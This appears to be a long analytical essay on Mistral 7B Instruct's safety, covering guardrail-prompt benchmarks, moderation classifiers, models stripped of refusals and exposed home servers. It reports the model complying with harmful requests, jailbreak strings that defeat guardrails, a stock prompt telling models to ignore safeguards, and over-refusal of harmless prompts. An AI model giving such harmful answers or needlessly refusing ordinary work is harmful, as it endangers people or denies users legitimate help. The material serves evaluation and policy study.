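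The delay weakens another of Mensch's arguments. According to an automated summary of a podcast interview on TubeGraph, he believes that regulators should press application makers to prove their products are safe. Application makers would then demand better models, which would put "second order pressure" on companies like Mistral. This could work well between a bank and a supplier it pays, but it works less well when the customer is a hobbyist who downloaded the model for free. Most of the legal pressure on applications has also yet to begin.

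### Is a language model like a programming language?

Mensch's analogy describes application developers' work well, since they use models somewhat like programming languages. They write instructions in a prompt, test the results and revise the instructions, and they can build a translation service or a game with the same model.

The comparison with C describes a conversation with a chat model much less well. A compiler only translates a programmer's code into a form that a computer can run. Someone who writes malware in C therefore has to know how the attack works or find out elsewhere, while someone who asks Mistral 7B Instruct for help with a murder needs to know only what to ask. Mensch replied that language models simply work at a "higher level of abstraction" than C. Programming tools have indeed been moving that way for decades, with each generation doing more of the work from shorter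 instructions. But if a tool does nearly all the work, its maker has more influence over the result than the makers of C had.

Malware also has an author whom the police can arrest. When a suicidal person asks a chatbot for instructions, the user is the one harmed, so a ban on misuse protects nobody. Mensch could say that whoever offered the chatbot to the public should have protected the user. That is a good answer for a commercial product, but it fails when someone runs the model at home without an application developer, although the technical skill required limited how many people did so in 2023.

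Programming languages are also a mixed example of leaving safety to others. C lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it, a common source of security holes. Newer languages such as Rust block most of these errors by default and let programmers turn off the protection where they need to. No law made the designers do this, so it does not count against Mensch's case in Brussels, but it suggests that makers of general-purpose tools can choose safe defaults without dictating what anyone builds.

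The chat model also wasn't neutral in the way Mensch meant. Its uneven refusals probably came from the training examples, which Mistral had chosen. Mistral can fairly say that it did not intend any of this and that developers were free to change it. But the model was going to have some limits either way, and Mistral accepted whatever limits the public datasets happened to contain instead of choosing them on purpose.

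Teichmann, a lawyer, proposes criteria for assigning duties, including control over the source of the harm and the ability to foresee it. A model developer controls the training and can foresee general problems such as toxic output, while the company that deploys the model controls who uses it and for what. Teichmann accepts that a developer who has given away the weights can't supervise later uses and should therefore have lighter legal duties. But Mistral had full control of the chat model until it released the model, so by these criteria it should have dealt with the obvious dangers, and application developers with those particular to their products.

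The analogy fits the base model best, because a developer has to do substantial work before the public can use it. Mistral had already done much of that work for the chat version, so that version is much closer to a finished product.

Mensch could reasonably reply that developers need a chat model to apply his method of making AI safe, which is to tell the model what it may not answer, because base models are bad at following instructions. Publishing a chat model without built-in refusals is consistent with what he said at the Sifted Summit. But the method protects the public only if developers include the instruction and the model obeys it.

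## How often the model complied with harmful requests, and what a guardrail prompt changed

Mensch's method for making an AI product safe was to tell the model what it must not answer. Researchers could test this on Mistral 7B Instruct because, by 5 October 2023, Mistral's documentation offered a guardrail prompt for it. The prompt has four short sentences, beginning with "Always assist with care, respect, and truth". It instructs the model to give useful but secure answers that are fair, positive, and free of harmful or prejudiced content, but it doesn't name any forbidden subjects.

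Outside researchers measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, with and without the guardrail prompt. Without it, the model complied with between about half and 86 per cent of the requests, depending on the test. The prompt reduced that share in every test, but in one the model still complied with 72 per cent.

### The XSTest results

Röttger and colleagues mainly wanted to detect false refusals, so they wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, with 25 prompts for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in killing a computer process, and others involve violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so the team also wrote 200 unsafe ones, each by changing a few words of a harmless prompt. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill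 a person".

They collected the model's answers without the guardrail prompt on 28 September, the day after the launch, and with it on 5 October. Three of them then labelled the answers by hand, with two people labelling each answer. They counted any direct attempt to answer, however poor, as full compliance, and declining to answer as full refusal. A partial refusal mixed the two, for example by objecting to a request and then fulfilling it. The labellers agreed on 97.6 per cent of the answers without the guardrail prompt and 93.8 per cent of those with it, and settled the rest by discussion.

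| Prompts | Guardrail prompt | Full refusal | Partial refusal | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unsafe | No | 47 (23.5%) | 25 (12.5%) | 128 (64%) |
| 200 unsafe | Yes | 175 (87.5%) | 18 (9%) | 7 (3.5%) |
| 250 harmless | No | 2 (0.8%) | 2 (0.8%) | 246 (98.4%) |
| 250 harmless | Yes | 24 (9.6%) | 23 (9.2%) | 203 (81.2%) |

The guardrail prompt cut full compliance with unsafe requests from 128 cases to seven. In those seven, the model gave instructions for theft and fraud, or argued for discrimination against trans and disabled people. Meanwhile, full or partial refusals of harmless requests rose from four to 47.

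The count of seven remaining harmful answers is probably slightly too low, because a partial refusal can still contain some of what the user asked for. The figure of 128 may be a little too high, because the labellers counted the model as complying when it said that a request for someone's private information was impossible to fulfil. Neither error is large enough to change the overall result.

GPT-4 was safer than Mistral's model with the guardrail prompt and also refused fewer harmless requests. It fully complied with one unsafe prompt and fully or partly refused 21 harmless ones.

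### Uneven refusals

404 Media had found that the model refused some harmful requests but answered similar ones. Its refusals followed a clearer pattern on XSTest, which includes 25 unsafe prompts in each of eight categories. Without the guardrail prompt, the model fully refused 20 of the 25 prompts that asked it to justify discrimination against a real group. It fully refused only 13 of 125 prompts in five other categories, most of which ask how to do something violent, illegal or self-destructive.

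Part of this difference comes from how Röttger and colleagues labeled the answers. They counted a reply to a prejudiced question as a refusal if it argued against the prejudice. A model that has only learned to disagree with bigots will therefore score well on such questions, but it has no equivalent way to score well on requests for instructions.

The training data may explain the rest, but this is an inference. Many public instruction datasets from 2023 contained answers written by ChatGPT, and these often included objections to prejudice. If Mistral used such datasets, its model would have learned to produce similar objections without any deliberate safety training. Mistral has not named the datasets, so outsiders cannot check. Röttger and colleagues could not check their own theory for the same reason. They suggest that models learn to react to words such as "killing" because those words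 mostly appear in dangerous contexts in the training data.

The guardrail prompt greatly reduced compliance with requests for dangerous instructions but had almost no effect on discrimination prompts. Full compliance fell from 106 cases to four in the five categories with 125 prompts, and stayed at two cases on the discrimination prompts. With the guardrail prompt, the model declined to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but justified it against trans and disabled people when asked nearly identical questions.

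### Which harmless questions it refused

Of the 47 harmless prompts that the model refused in full or in part, 31 belong to three types that Röttger and colleagues call contrived. These ask about absurd prejudices against real groups, real prejudices against things like grapes, and the private details of fictional people. For example, the model made up a social security number for James Bond without the guardrail prompt but declined to share one when the prompt was added, a refusal few users would mind.

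Another nine refusals involved dangerous acts in a safe setting, such as a game or a film. When a film director asked how best to blow up a fake hospital, the model replied that doing so would be unethical. Such refusals would irritate a screenwriter and be a more serious problem for a company that builds writing software.

The model refused only seven of the 75 XSTest prompts most like everyday speech, which use double meanings, figures of speech or harmless targets such as weeds. It refused none of the 75 about definitions, historical events and public figures. In its October paper, Mistral AI illustrated the guardrail prompt with a question about killing a Linux process, which its model answered and Llama 2 refused. The example was fair, since the model also answered 23 of the 25 XSTest prompts with double meanings.

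Röttger and colleagues argue that many applications should tolerate some false refusals, which do not obviously cause harm, if this makes a model much safer. But refusing to help a depressed person could do harm. In *Mistral*, a complaint posted on Hugging Face, a user of the site's own chat service reported that Mixtral 8x7B, a larger Mistral model, had refused to answer a question from someone who was depressed and wanted to improve their situation. The user suspected that the service had switched on a "safe mode" for Mistral's models, but was guessing. This is also only one person's account, and it does not concern Mistral 7B.

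In XSTest, the guardrail prompt had a better effect on a related question. When asked what suicide is, Mistral 7B Instruct gave a definition with or without the prompt, but with the prompt it also urged anyone with suicidal thoughts to get professional help immediately.

Guardrail prompts cause false refusals in other models too. *MOSSBench* (2024) tested models that handle both images and text on harmless requests likely to trigger refusals. It found that a safety instruction raised refusals by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 29 to 45 per cent. Safety training can also cause false refusals, but how many depends on the training examples. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 256 safety examples. The model answered 48 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts when the examples contained only stock refusals, and 71 per cent when they contained only explanations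 of why a request was harmful.

### How the guardrail prompt works inside the model

A guardrail prompt might reduce harmful answers by helping the model recognise that a request is harmful, or by making it more inclined to refuse. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which, using eight small chat models, including Mistral 7B Instruct.

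The researchers had ChatGPT's underlying model write 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones in pairs that shared a verb, such as disposing of evidence and disposing of recyclable materials. Each chat model turns a question into a long list of numbers before it starts to answer. The researchers compressed these lists into two dimensions and plotted each question as a point on a chart to see where the points fell.

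Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a guardrail prompt, so Mistral's model could evidently distinguish them, but it answered both. Adding a guardrail prompt tended to move both groups in the direction where refusals become more likely, without noticeably widening the gap between them.

This explains why the same four sentences can stop a harmful answer and also block a harmless one. It also gives Mensch's method some support, because the model has already learned from its training what is dangerous, and a short instruction makes it apply what it learned much more often. But the instruction is imprecise, so the model can wrongly refuse or answer borderline questions.

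### Why these are not real-world rates

Röttger and colleagues chose harmless prompts for XSTest that seemed likely to cause false refusals, so the 19 per cent refusal rate for Mistral 7B Instruct with the guardrail prompt does not show how often it would refuse ordinary questions. Zheng and colleagues tested the same model on harmless questions that do not sound alarming, using a slightly reworded version of the guardrail prompt, and found no refusals in 2,000 answers.

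XSTest does not show that 64 per cent of real harmful requests would succeed without the guardrail prompt, because its unsafe prompts are single English sentences, each asked once. Real users hold longer conversations, write in other languages and try again when they fail. Röttger and colleagues also found that small changes in wording sometimes turned a refusal into compliance, or the reverse.

The benefit of a guardrail prompt depends heavily on what people ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful and 1,000 are harmless but sound alarming. At XSTest's rates, the guardrail prompt would prevent about 60 harmful answers and cause about 170 extra refusals, many of them partial. Whether that is a good trade depends on the application, but it clearly would be if the harmful answers were suicide instructions and the refused questions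 were about fictional characters such as James Bond.

### SimpleSafetyTests and its two figures

*SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is a simpler test than XSTest. Röttger and two other members of the XSTest team worked on both, so the two are not fully independent. The simpler test has 100 prompts that almost any application should refuse, with 20 in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Half are questions and half are commands. The researchers gave them to 15 models, with and without Mistral's guardrail prompt. Three trained annotators labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used.

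Without the guardrail prompt, Mistral's model gave unsafe answers to 35 per cent of the prompts on child abuse, 40 per cent on illegal items, 50 per cent on physical harm, 55 per cent on suicide and related subjects, and 65 per cent on scams. The paper's table and one passage of its text give an overall figure of 49 per cent, while another passage gives 46 per cent, falling to 10 per cent with the guardrail prompt. The paper does not explain the difference. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it is the average of the results for the five areas, but the improvement is large either way.

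Three other open models gave unsafe answers at least as often as Mistral's model, while Llama 2 gave none. Vidgen and colleagues recommend that developers using open models consider a guardrail prompt as a "first line of defense".

The same guardrail prompt had very different effects on different models. Across all 15 models tested, it reduced unsafe answers from 25 to 16 per cent on average, a much smaller improvement than for Mistral's own model. Dolly's unsafe answers rose slightly, from 69 to 73 per cent. A developer who copies a guardrail prompt from one model to another therefore needs to test it again.

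### Asking the same question 20 times

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a question once may answer it the next time. XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests removed nearly all of this randomness, but Zheng and colleagues kept it and collected 20 answers to each of their 100 harmful questions. LlamaGuard, Meta's moderation classifier, labeled the answers safe or unsafe.

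Without a guardrail prompt, Mistral 7B Instruct gave 1,047 harmful answers out of 2,000. With the reworded version of Mistral's prompt, it gave 109, or about 5 per cent, which seems close to XSTest's result. But those 109 answers were spread over 31 questions, so someone who kept asking would have got a harmful answer to almost a third of the questions within 20 attempts. This matters most in a finished product, whose users cannot see or change the guardrail prompt.

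Zheng and colleagues also tested Mistral's prompt on two existing collections of harmful requests, where it did much worse. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 questions, compliance fell only from 77 to 45 per cent. On the first 100 requests in AdvBench, which are commands using verbs such as "write" or "develop" rather than questions, it fell from 86 to 72 per cent.

| Test | What the figure counts | Without guardrail prompt | With guardrail prompt |
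|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (Röttger and colleagues) | Full compliance with 200 unsafe prompts | 64% | 3.5% |
| SimpleSafetyTests (Vidgen and colleagues) | Unsafe answers to 100 prompts | 49% or 46% | 10% |
| How-to questions (Zheng and colleagues) | Harmful answers out of 2,000 | 52% | 5% |
| Same questions | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 20 | 65% | 31% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Compliance with 100 questions | 77% | 45% |
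| AdvBench | Compliance with 100 commands | 86% | 72% |

Meta's guardrail prompt for Llama 2, which is longer than Mistral's and lists more kinds of forbidden content, was better at preventing harmful answers from Mistral's model. With Meta's prompt, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 20 of the how-to questions, compared with 31 with Mistral's, and its compliance on AdvBench was 62 per cent, compared with 72. But Meta's prompt also led the model to refuse five of the 100 harmless questions at least once, while Mistral's led it to refuse none.

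Even Meta's prompt gave limited protection against strings of characters designed to defeat a model's safeguards. When the researchers added these strings to the AdvBench requests, the model complied with 88 per cent of requests without a guardrail prompt and 66 per cent with Meta's. They concluded that such prompts are "far from sufficient" without extensive safety training.

### Mistral's claim of 100 per cent

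Mistral claimed that the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts when given the guardrail prompt. That is hard to reconcile with 72 per cent compliance on AdvBench, but fairly close to XSTest's result. The model declined 193 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts (96.5 per cent) if partial refusals count as declining, or 87.5 per cent if they do not. Mistral did not explain how it judged the answers.

The measured refusal rate can depend heavily on how the answers are labelled. Röttger and colleagues labelled the XSTest answers by hand, which gave a refusal rate of 96.5 per cent for the 200 unsafe prompts when the model had the guardrail prompt. They also ran a simple program that looked for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and it counted refusals in 67 per cent of the same answers. GPT-4 found full or partial refusals in 68.5 per cent.

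If many of Mistral's 175 prompts were Röttger's, Mistral and Röttger were testing similar questions and would naturally get similar results. Mistral may also have adjusted the wording of its guardrail prompt until the model refused all 175. There is no evidence that it did, but this would explain why the guardrail prompt did so well on those questions and so badly on AdvBench, which someone else had written. Mistral has not published its results in as much detail as Röttger and colleagues, who released their labels for all 450 XSTest prompts, so outsiders cannot check.

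Mistral also measured whether the guardrail prompt made the model less useful. With the prompt, the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that GPT-4 grades out of ten, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. Meta's guardrail prompt lowered it further, to 6.38, which fits the finding that Meta's was stricter. Both losses were small, but either put Mistral's model slightly below the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, whose official score was 6.65.

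Zheng and colleagues found no such loss on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, which uses another model to compare answers to harmless instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers. Mistral 7B Instruct won 56 per cent of the comparisons without a guardrail prompt and 65 per cent with Mistral's. They used only 100 instructions, so the increase could be partly due to chance. Still, the two results suggest that the prompt's main drawback was the false refusals, and that answers to ordinary questions were about as good as before.

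### Using the model as its own moderator

Mistral proposed a second safeguard in the same paper. A developer could use just a written instruction to have Mistral 7B Instruct classify a user's message, or its own answer, as acceptable or as belonging to a category such as illegal activity, hateful or violent content, or unqualified medical advice. The application could then block whatever the model flagged.

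Mistral tested this on its own collection of prompts, half ordinary and half adversarial, and reported a precision of 99.4 per cent and a recall of 95.6 per cent. It counted acceptable prompts as the "positives", so recall is the share of acceptable prompts that the model let through, and precision is the share of the prompts it let through that were acceptable. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the model would have wrongly flagged 44 acceptable ones and missed about six harmful ones.

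Vidgen and colleagues got a far worse result when they used Mistral's moderation prompt to judge the 3,000 answers from SimpleSafetyTests. Its overall accuracy was 45 per cent. It correctly identified 75 per cent of the 608 unsafe answers but only 38 per cent of the 2,392 safe ones, so it flagged nearly 1,500 safe answers as harmful. Labelling every answer safe would have been 80 per cent accurate. GPT-4 reached 89 per cent with an instruction that the researchers wrote themselves.

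The two tests asked for different things. Mistral's collection included ordinary prompts, which are presumably easy to tell apart from adversarial ones. In SimpleSafetyTests every question is dangerous, and the classifier has to decide whether the answer is. If a user asks how to make a bomb and the model declines, the exchange is safe, but it still contains a question about bombs. The moderation prompt probably reacted to the question. When Vidgen and colleagues gave it only the 100 questions, it flagged 89 of them, which is much closer to Mistral's results. (Even that figure proves little, because there were no harmless questions among them, and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100.)

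Both sets of numbers could therefore be accurate. A developer could reasonably have used the moderation prompt to screen incoming messages, after checking how many harmless ones it blocked. But it would have blocked a large share of good refusals and warnings if used to check the model's answers. Mistral recommended it for both purposes but reported results only for screening prompts. On Hugging Face, Quetzalcoatl-homotopy asked for a sample of the data behind the 99.4 per cent figure, and nobody replied in the thread.

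Mistral later moved away from written instructions. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced a separate classifier that the company trained for moderation, and its documentation now marks the guardrail prompt as deprecated. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* instead recommends rules that developers include in their requests to the company's online service. These rules don't apply to copies of Mistral 7B that people run on their own machines.

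## Whether application developers add the guardrails

A guardrail prompt or a moderation classifier protects people only if someone switches it on. Mensch's position assumes that application developers will do so, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. There appears to be no count of how many products built on Mistral 7B had guardrails, or of how many products built on open-weight models have them today. The evidence is indirect and differs greatly depending on who is using the model.

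Mistral's licence allowed several kinds of user, not only "the application maker" Mensch spoke of. Companies could build products such as customer-service chatbots, and hosting services could run the model on their own servers for customers to prompt. Researchers and hobbyists could publish modified versions. Individuals could run the model at home, with no application developer involved.

### Businesses with a product to protect

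The best defense of Mistral is that businesses have their own reasons to add guardrails. A bank whose chatbot explains how to launder money will lose customers and face questions from its regulator, and it may also face product liability claims. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all offer moderation services, which suggests demand for them. Vidgen and colleagues criticized many open models but accepted that many application developers use such services, guardrail prompts or other protections, though they gave no figure.

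Free tools exist too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, includes an inventory of them. Some work only in English, and one of Nvidia's classifiers has 7 billion parameters, about as many as Mistral 7B.

These reasons are strongest for established companies with a reputation and a legal department, and weaker for an anonymous app that can reappear under a new name. Some products sell because they refuse no requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.

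### Do the guardrails on offer work?

A company that adds a guardrail could still choose one that misses most unsafe answers. When Vidgen and colleagues tested Mistral's moderation prompt in January 2024, they also ran four other classifiers on the same answers from SimpleSafetyTests. OpenAI's moderation service caught 29 per cent of the unsafe answers, and Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, caught 18 per cent. Meta's LlamaGuard caught only 1 per cent of the unsafe answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

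The classifiers missed unsafe answers partly because their categories did not match the dangers. OpenAI's service had no category for illegal items and caught none of the unsafe answers about them. GPT-4, given the researchers' own instruction, caught 95 per cent of all the unsafe answers. Vidgen and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to live products, but a developer would have been badly mistaken to assume that adding a well-known classifier was enough.

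Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared a larger and newer set of guardrails. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they tested, so the comparison is not independent. They also compiled some of the test prompts, including a set of very long ones on which their company's product got a perfect score. The table therefore uses only prompts from other sources. Scores run from 0 to 1. A low score in the first column mostly reflects missed attacks, and a low score in the next two reflects harmless prompts wrongly blocked.

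| Guardrail | Disguised harmful requests | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | Ordinary prompts | Average delay on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.07 seconds |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.785 | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.20 seconds |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.608 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.28 seconds |
| LlamaGuard | 0.636 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.96 seconds |
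| NeMo Guardrails, using GPT-4o mini | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.69 seconds |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.843 | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.05 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to reason first | 0.895 | 0.857 | 0.972 | 8.59 seconds |

Microsoft's service blocked almost no prompts, harmful or harmless, which is why it looks perfect on the harmless ones. Amazon's service caught far more attacks but blocked most of one collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts. Claude did well on attacks but took more than eight seconds per message. People often choose a 7-billion-parameter model because it is fast and cheap, and waiting for a much larger model to check each message would remove that advantage.

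Mensch's claim is therefore plausible for established businesses, provided they test what they install. It has much less support where nobody is selling a finished product.

### Zephyr

Within weeks of Mistral 7B's release, Hugging Face's H4 team (for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy") built a chat model called Zephyr on the base model. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team fine-tuned it almost entirely on the output of other models.

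Zephyr's developers started with 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and cut them to about 200,000. They fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model on these, then used 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had rated, to train it to prefer the top-rated answer to one of the other three, picked at random. The training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.84 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

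Tunstall and colleagues note that their work "does not consider safety considerations", such as whether the model produces harmful outputs or illegal advice. They explain that suitable safety data would be harder to produce by this method, and leave the problem to future work.

They also removed some of the caution already in the data. An early version of the model prefaced its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car, so the team filtered such responses out. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* states more broadly that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. Neither document gives the number of refusals the team removed.

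Zephyr complicates Mensch's argument that application developers will add the guardrails. Its makers were capable and, judging by their name, interested in harmlessness, but they had a reason to take guardrails out. Research teams gain attention by scoring well on benchmarks, and MT-Bench measures how well a model handles ordinary tasks, not whether it refuses to help with a fraud.

Without a guardrail prompt, the first version of Zephyr (alpha) gave unsafe answers to 9 per cent of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and the second (beta) to 36 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for Mistral 7B Instruct. Both were safer than Mistral's own chat model, probably because some of ChatGPT's cautious answers remained after the filtering. With Mistral's guardrail prompt, beta's figure fell to 17 per cent.

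The difference between the two versions is harder to explain. According to Vidgen and colleagues, both were trained from the same base model on the same datasets, and differed only in training details such as the number of passes over the data. Yet beta gave four times as many unsafe answers as alpha overall, and it answered seven of the 20 physical harm prompts unsafely, while alpha answered none unsafely. An application developer who tested alpha, was satisfied, and switched to beta for its better answers would have lost most of alpha's safety without any warning.

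In the team's defence, Zephyr began as a research project, and its makers were open about what they had left out, as Röttger had asked Mistral to be. They did not do the testing Röttger had also asked for.

### Hosting services

Replicate, a service that runs models for its customers, soon offered Zephyr beta. Its *zephyr 7b beta* page repeats the makers' warning about problematic text and adds that people should use the model only for education and research. It also thanks TheBloke for the compressed version that Replicate serves. The model had by then passed from Mistral to Hugging Face's team, then to TheBloke and then to Replicate, and there is no sign that any of them added a guardrail. Another compressed copy on Hugging Face likewise repeats a notice that the model lacks the response filtering that ChatGPT has.

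SimpleSafetyTests gives a rough check on whether hosting services block unsafe answers, because Vidgen and colleagues ran all the open models through Replicate in November 2023. They received unsafe answers from Zephyr and Mistral 7B Instruct, so Replicate evidently did not block them by default.

A host is in a much better position than Mistral to prevent misuse, since it handles every prompt and can close accounts. But its customers are mostly developers and researchers, who want the model's output unaltered. The host can also argue, as Mensch did, that safety is up to whoever builds the final product. If every party in the chain says this, the public may use a model that nobody has made safe.

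### Modified versions

Most people who publish modified models do not mention safety. For *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 models that others had made from four small open-weight models with one to two billion parameters. They filtered the models' descriptions by keyword, then used a language model to judge whether each remaining description documented any safety aim or measure. They found that 147 did, or about 5 per cent. Among 3,353 versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is closer in size to Mistral 7B, 324 did, or about 10 per cent.

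Those figures overstate protection, because a description counted even if it announced that the publisher had removed the model's refusals. A model whose description does not mention safety may still be safe, since someone who modifies a model that already refuses harmful requests may leave that behaviour largely intact. But developers who started from Mistral 7B had no safety training to preserve.

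Popular models have fuller descriptions, but these are often no more useful. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. About 75 per cent of their descriptions included safety information, but this was frequently a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of any test. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) similarly found that the 100 descriptions it sampled often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth. Application developers can learn little from such statements about which guardrails to add.

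Some publishers deliberately remove safeguards from models, so they will not add the missing guardrails. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and the site had flagged only 16.5 per cent of them as not suitable for all audiences. 10a Labs, which counted only original models, found 3,471. Such models are a small minority of those on the site, and many of their users have legitimate purposes.

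Mensch assigned responsibility for safety to application developers, but the licence Mistral chose, Apache 2.0, did not require them to add guardrails and gave Mistral no way to make them do so. Chae and colleagues argue that even a separate use policy would probably carry little legal weight alongside Apache 2.0. Only 21 per cent of the 500 popular models came with a use policy. Mistral could have attached conditions through a custom licence, as Meta did, though it would have struggled to detect violations.

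### Private servers and home computers

Ollama is a free program that lets people run open-weight models on their own machines. It normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, with no password required. Researchers can find these servers by scanning the internet and get a rare view of how people run models themselves.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such servers over 293 days. Many were on home internet connections. At least 201 used a standard prompt that tells the model to ignore its safeguards, and the true number is higher because the researchers could read only some of the prompts. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the system prompts for about a quarter of the models, and judged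 that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm. They did not report how many contained a guardrail prompt, the figure needed to test Mensch's claim.

Mistral's models were common on these machines. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for exposed servers in the year to February 2026. A model labelled "mistral" was the fifth most common and appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. The label does not show which version it was.

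Xu and colleagues measured whether people maintained their Ollama servers, though they did not look for guardrails either. They tracked servers running versions that lacked fixes for five known security flaws. By the end of the year, between 0.4 and 2.9 per cent had installed a fixed version at the same internet address, while many others had disappeared. People who do not install a free security update are unlikely to have set up and tested a moderation classifier.

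Exposed servers are a skewed sample, because a careful operator would put the server behind a firewall, where no scan would find it. The scans also miss ordinary users who run a model privately on a laptop. These users have no customers or regulators to satisfy, so the commercial and legal reasons for adding guardrails do not apply to them. Unless they add their own protections, they have only those in the weights or the software they downloaded.

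Model developers can anticipate that people will run their models themselves. Microsoft told Reuters that before it releases a model, it assesses the risks of people hosting it themselves and exposing it to the internet. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, said in the same report that AI companies are not responsible for every misuse of an open model but still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms. Home use of Mistral 7B was foreseeable because Mistral had released the model as a torrent that anyone could download and run.

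## What Mistral did with its later models, 2023 to 2026

Mistral kept to Mensch's principle that application developers should set the limits, and in October 2025 it was still telling users that its open models had no safety tuning. But it did build the moderation tools that Mensch had said companies like his should supply, though the first took 13 months and the first that people could run on their own machines took almost three years. By 2026 its newest models refused most plainly harmful requests without a guardrail prompt. Mistral has disclosed little about how it tests its models.

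### "Not tuned for safety"

Mistral released a stronger model, Mixtral 8x7B, two days after the December 2023 deal on the AI Act. It has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each fragment of text, so it runs faster than its size suggests. Mistral also updated Mistral 7B twice. According to Mistral's *Model weights*, the documentation page for its downloads, the changes were technical. Version 0.2 removed a shortcut that limited how much earlier text the first version looked back over at each step. Version 0.3 has a slightly larger vocabulary and can call other software.

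In a copy of that page from October 2025, Mistral said its open models, both base and chat versions, were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted "to empower users to test and refine moderation" for their own purposes. It referred anyone who wanted a safer model to its guardrail tutorial. It is unclear whether Mistral has kept this wording since then.

This is more candid than the September 2023 note, in which Mistral did not say whether it left moderation out on purpose. It also covers much more than a quick demonstration, since the models on the page included Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, and several that accept images.

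Like the earlier note, the sentence meets Röttger's complaint about labelling but not the one about evaluation.

Mensch described an application maker standing between the model and the public, which fits Mixtral better than Mistral 7B. Mistral lists a minimum of 16 gigabytes of graphics memory for running Mistral 7B and 100 for Mixtral. Most home computers therefore could not run the full version of Mixtral, though people do run compressed copies.

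Mistral also began to limit commercial use of some of its weights. It had released Mistral 7B and Mixtral under Apache 2.0, but it released Mistral Large, Pixtral Large and Ministral 8B under a research licence, and companies had to buy a separate licence to use them commercially. The motive seems to have been revenue rather than safety, but Mistral could evidently restrict the use of downloadable models when it wanted to.

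### The moderation service

Until November 2024, the guardrails Mistral offered developers were written instructions, which had produced mixed results. On 7 November, the company launched a moderation service, a classifier that runs on Mistral's servers. Mistral trained it in 11 languages to judge the last message of a conversation in context, because a remark that is harmless alone can be harmful as a reply.

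The service had nine categories. Six covered sexual content, hate, violence, dangerous or criminal content, self-harm and personal information, and the other three covered tailored medical, financial and legal advice. Mistral AI used the same service in its own chatbot, Le Chat. As the maker of that application, it did what Mensch had said application makers should do.

Mistral has since replaced this version with 26.03, which separates dangerous from criminal content and adds a category for jailbreaking, or prompts meant to bypass a model's limits. The new version has eleven categories in total, and Mistral lists it as free.

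Developers can turn on the classifier in an ordinary request to Mistral's servers. They set a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category, and the service blocks any message that scores above a threshold before it reaches the model. A hospital, for example, could turn off the medical category and keep the rest.

However, these guardrails check only what the user writes, according to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*. If an innocent-looking question draws a harmful answer, the answer reaches the user unless the developer has written code to send it to the classifier separately. Developers must also choose whether to block messages when the classifier stops working. All of this protection is optional, so a customer who does nothing gets none of it.

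### How Shieldstral turns a question into a score

On 4 August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a classifier that people can download and run themselves. It has 3 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, and needs only one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Each request to Shieldstral contains a yes-or-no question, the material to judge, and a context that sets how strict the judgment should be and can include a definition of unsafe content. The material can be a user's message, a model's answer, both, or an image.

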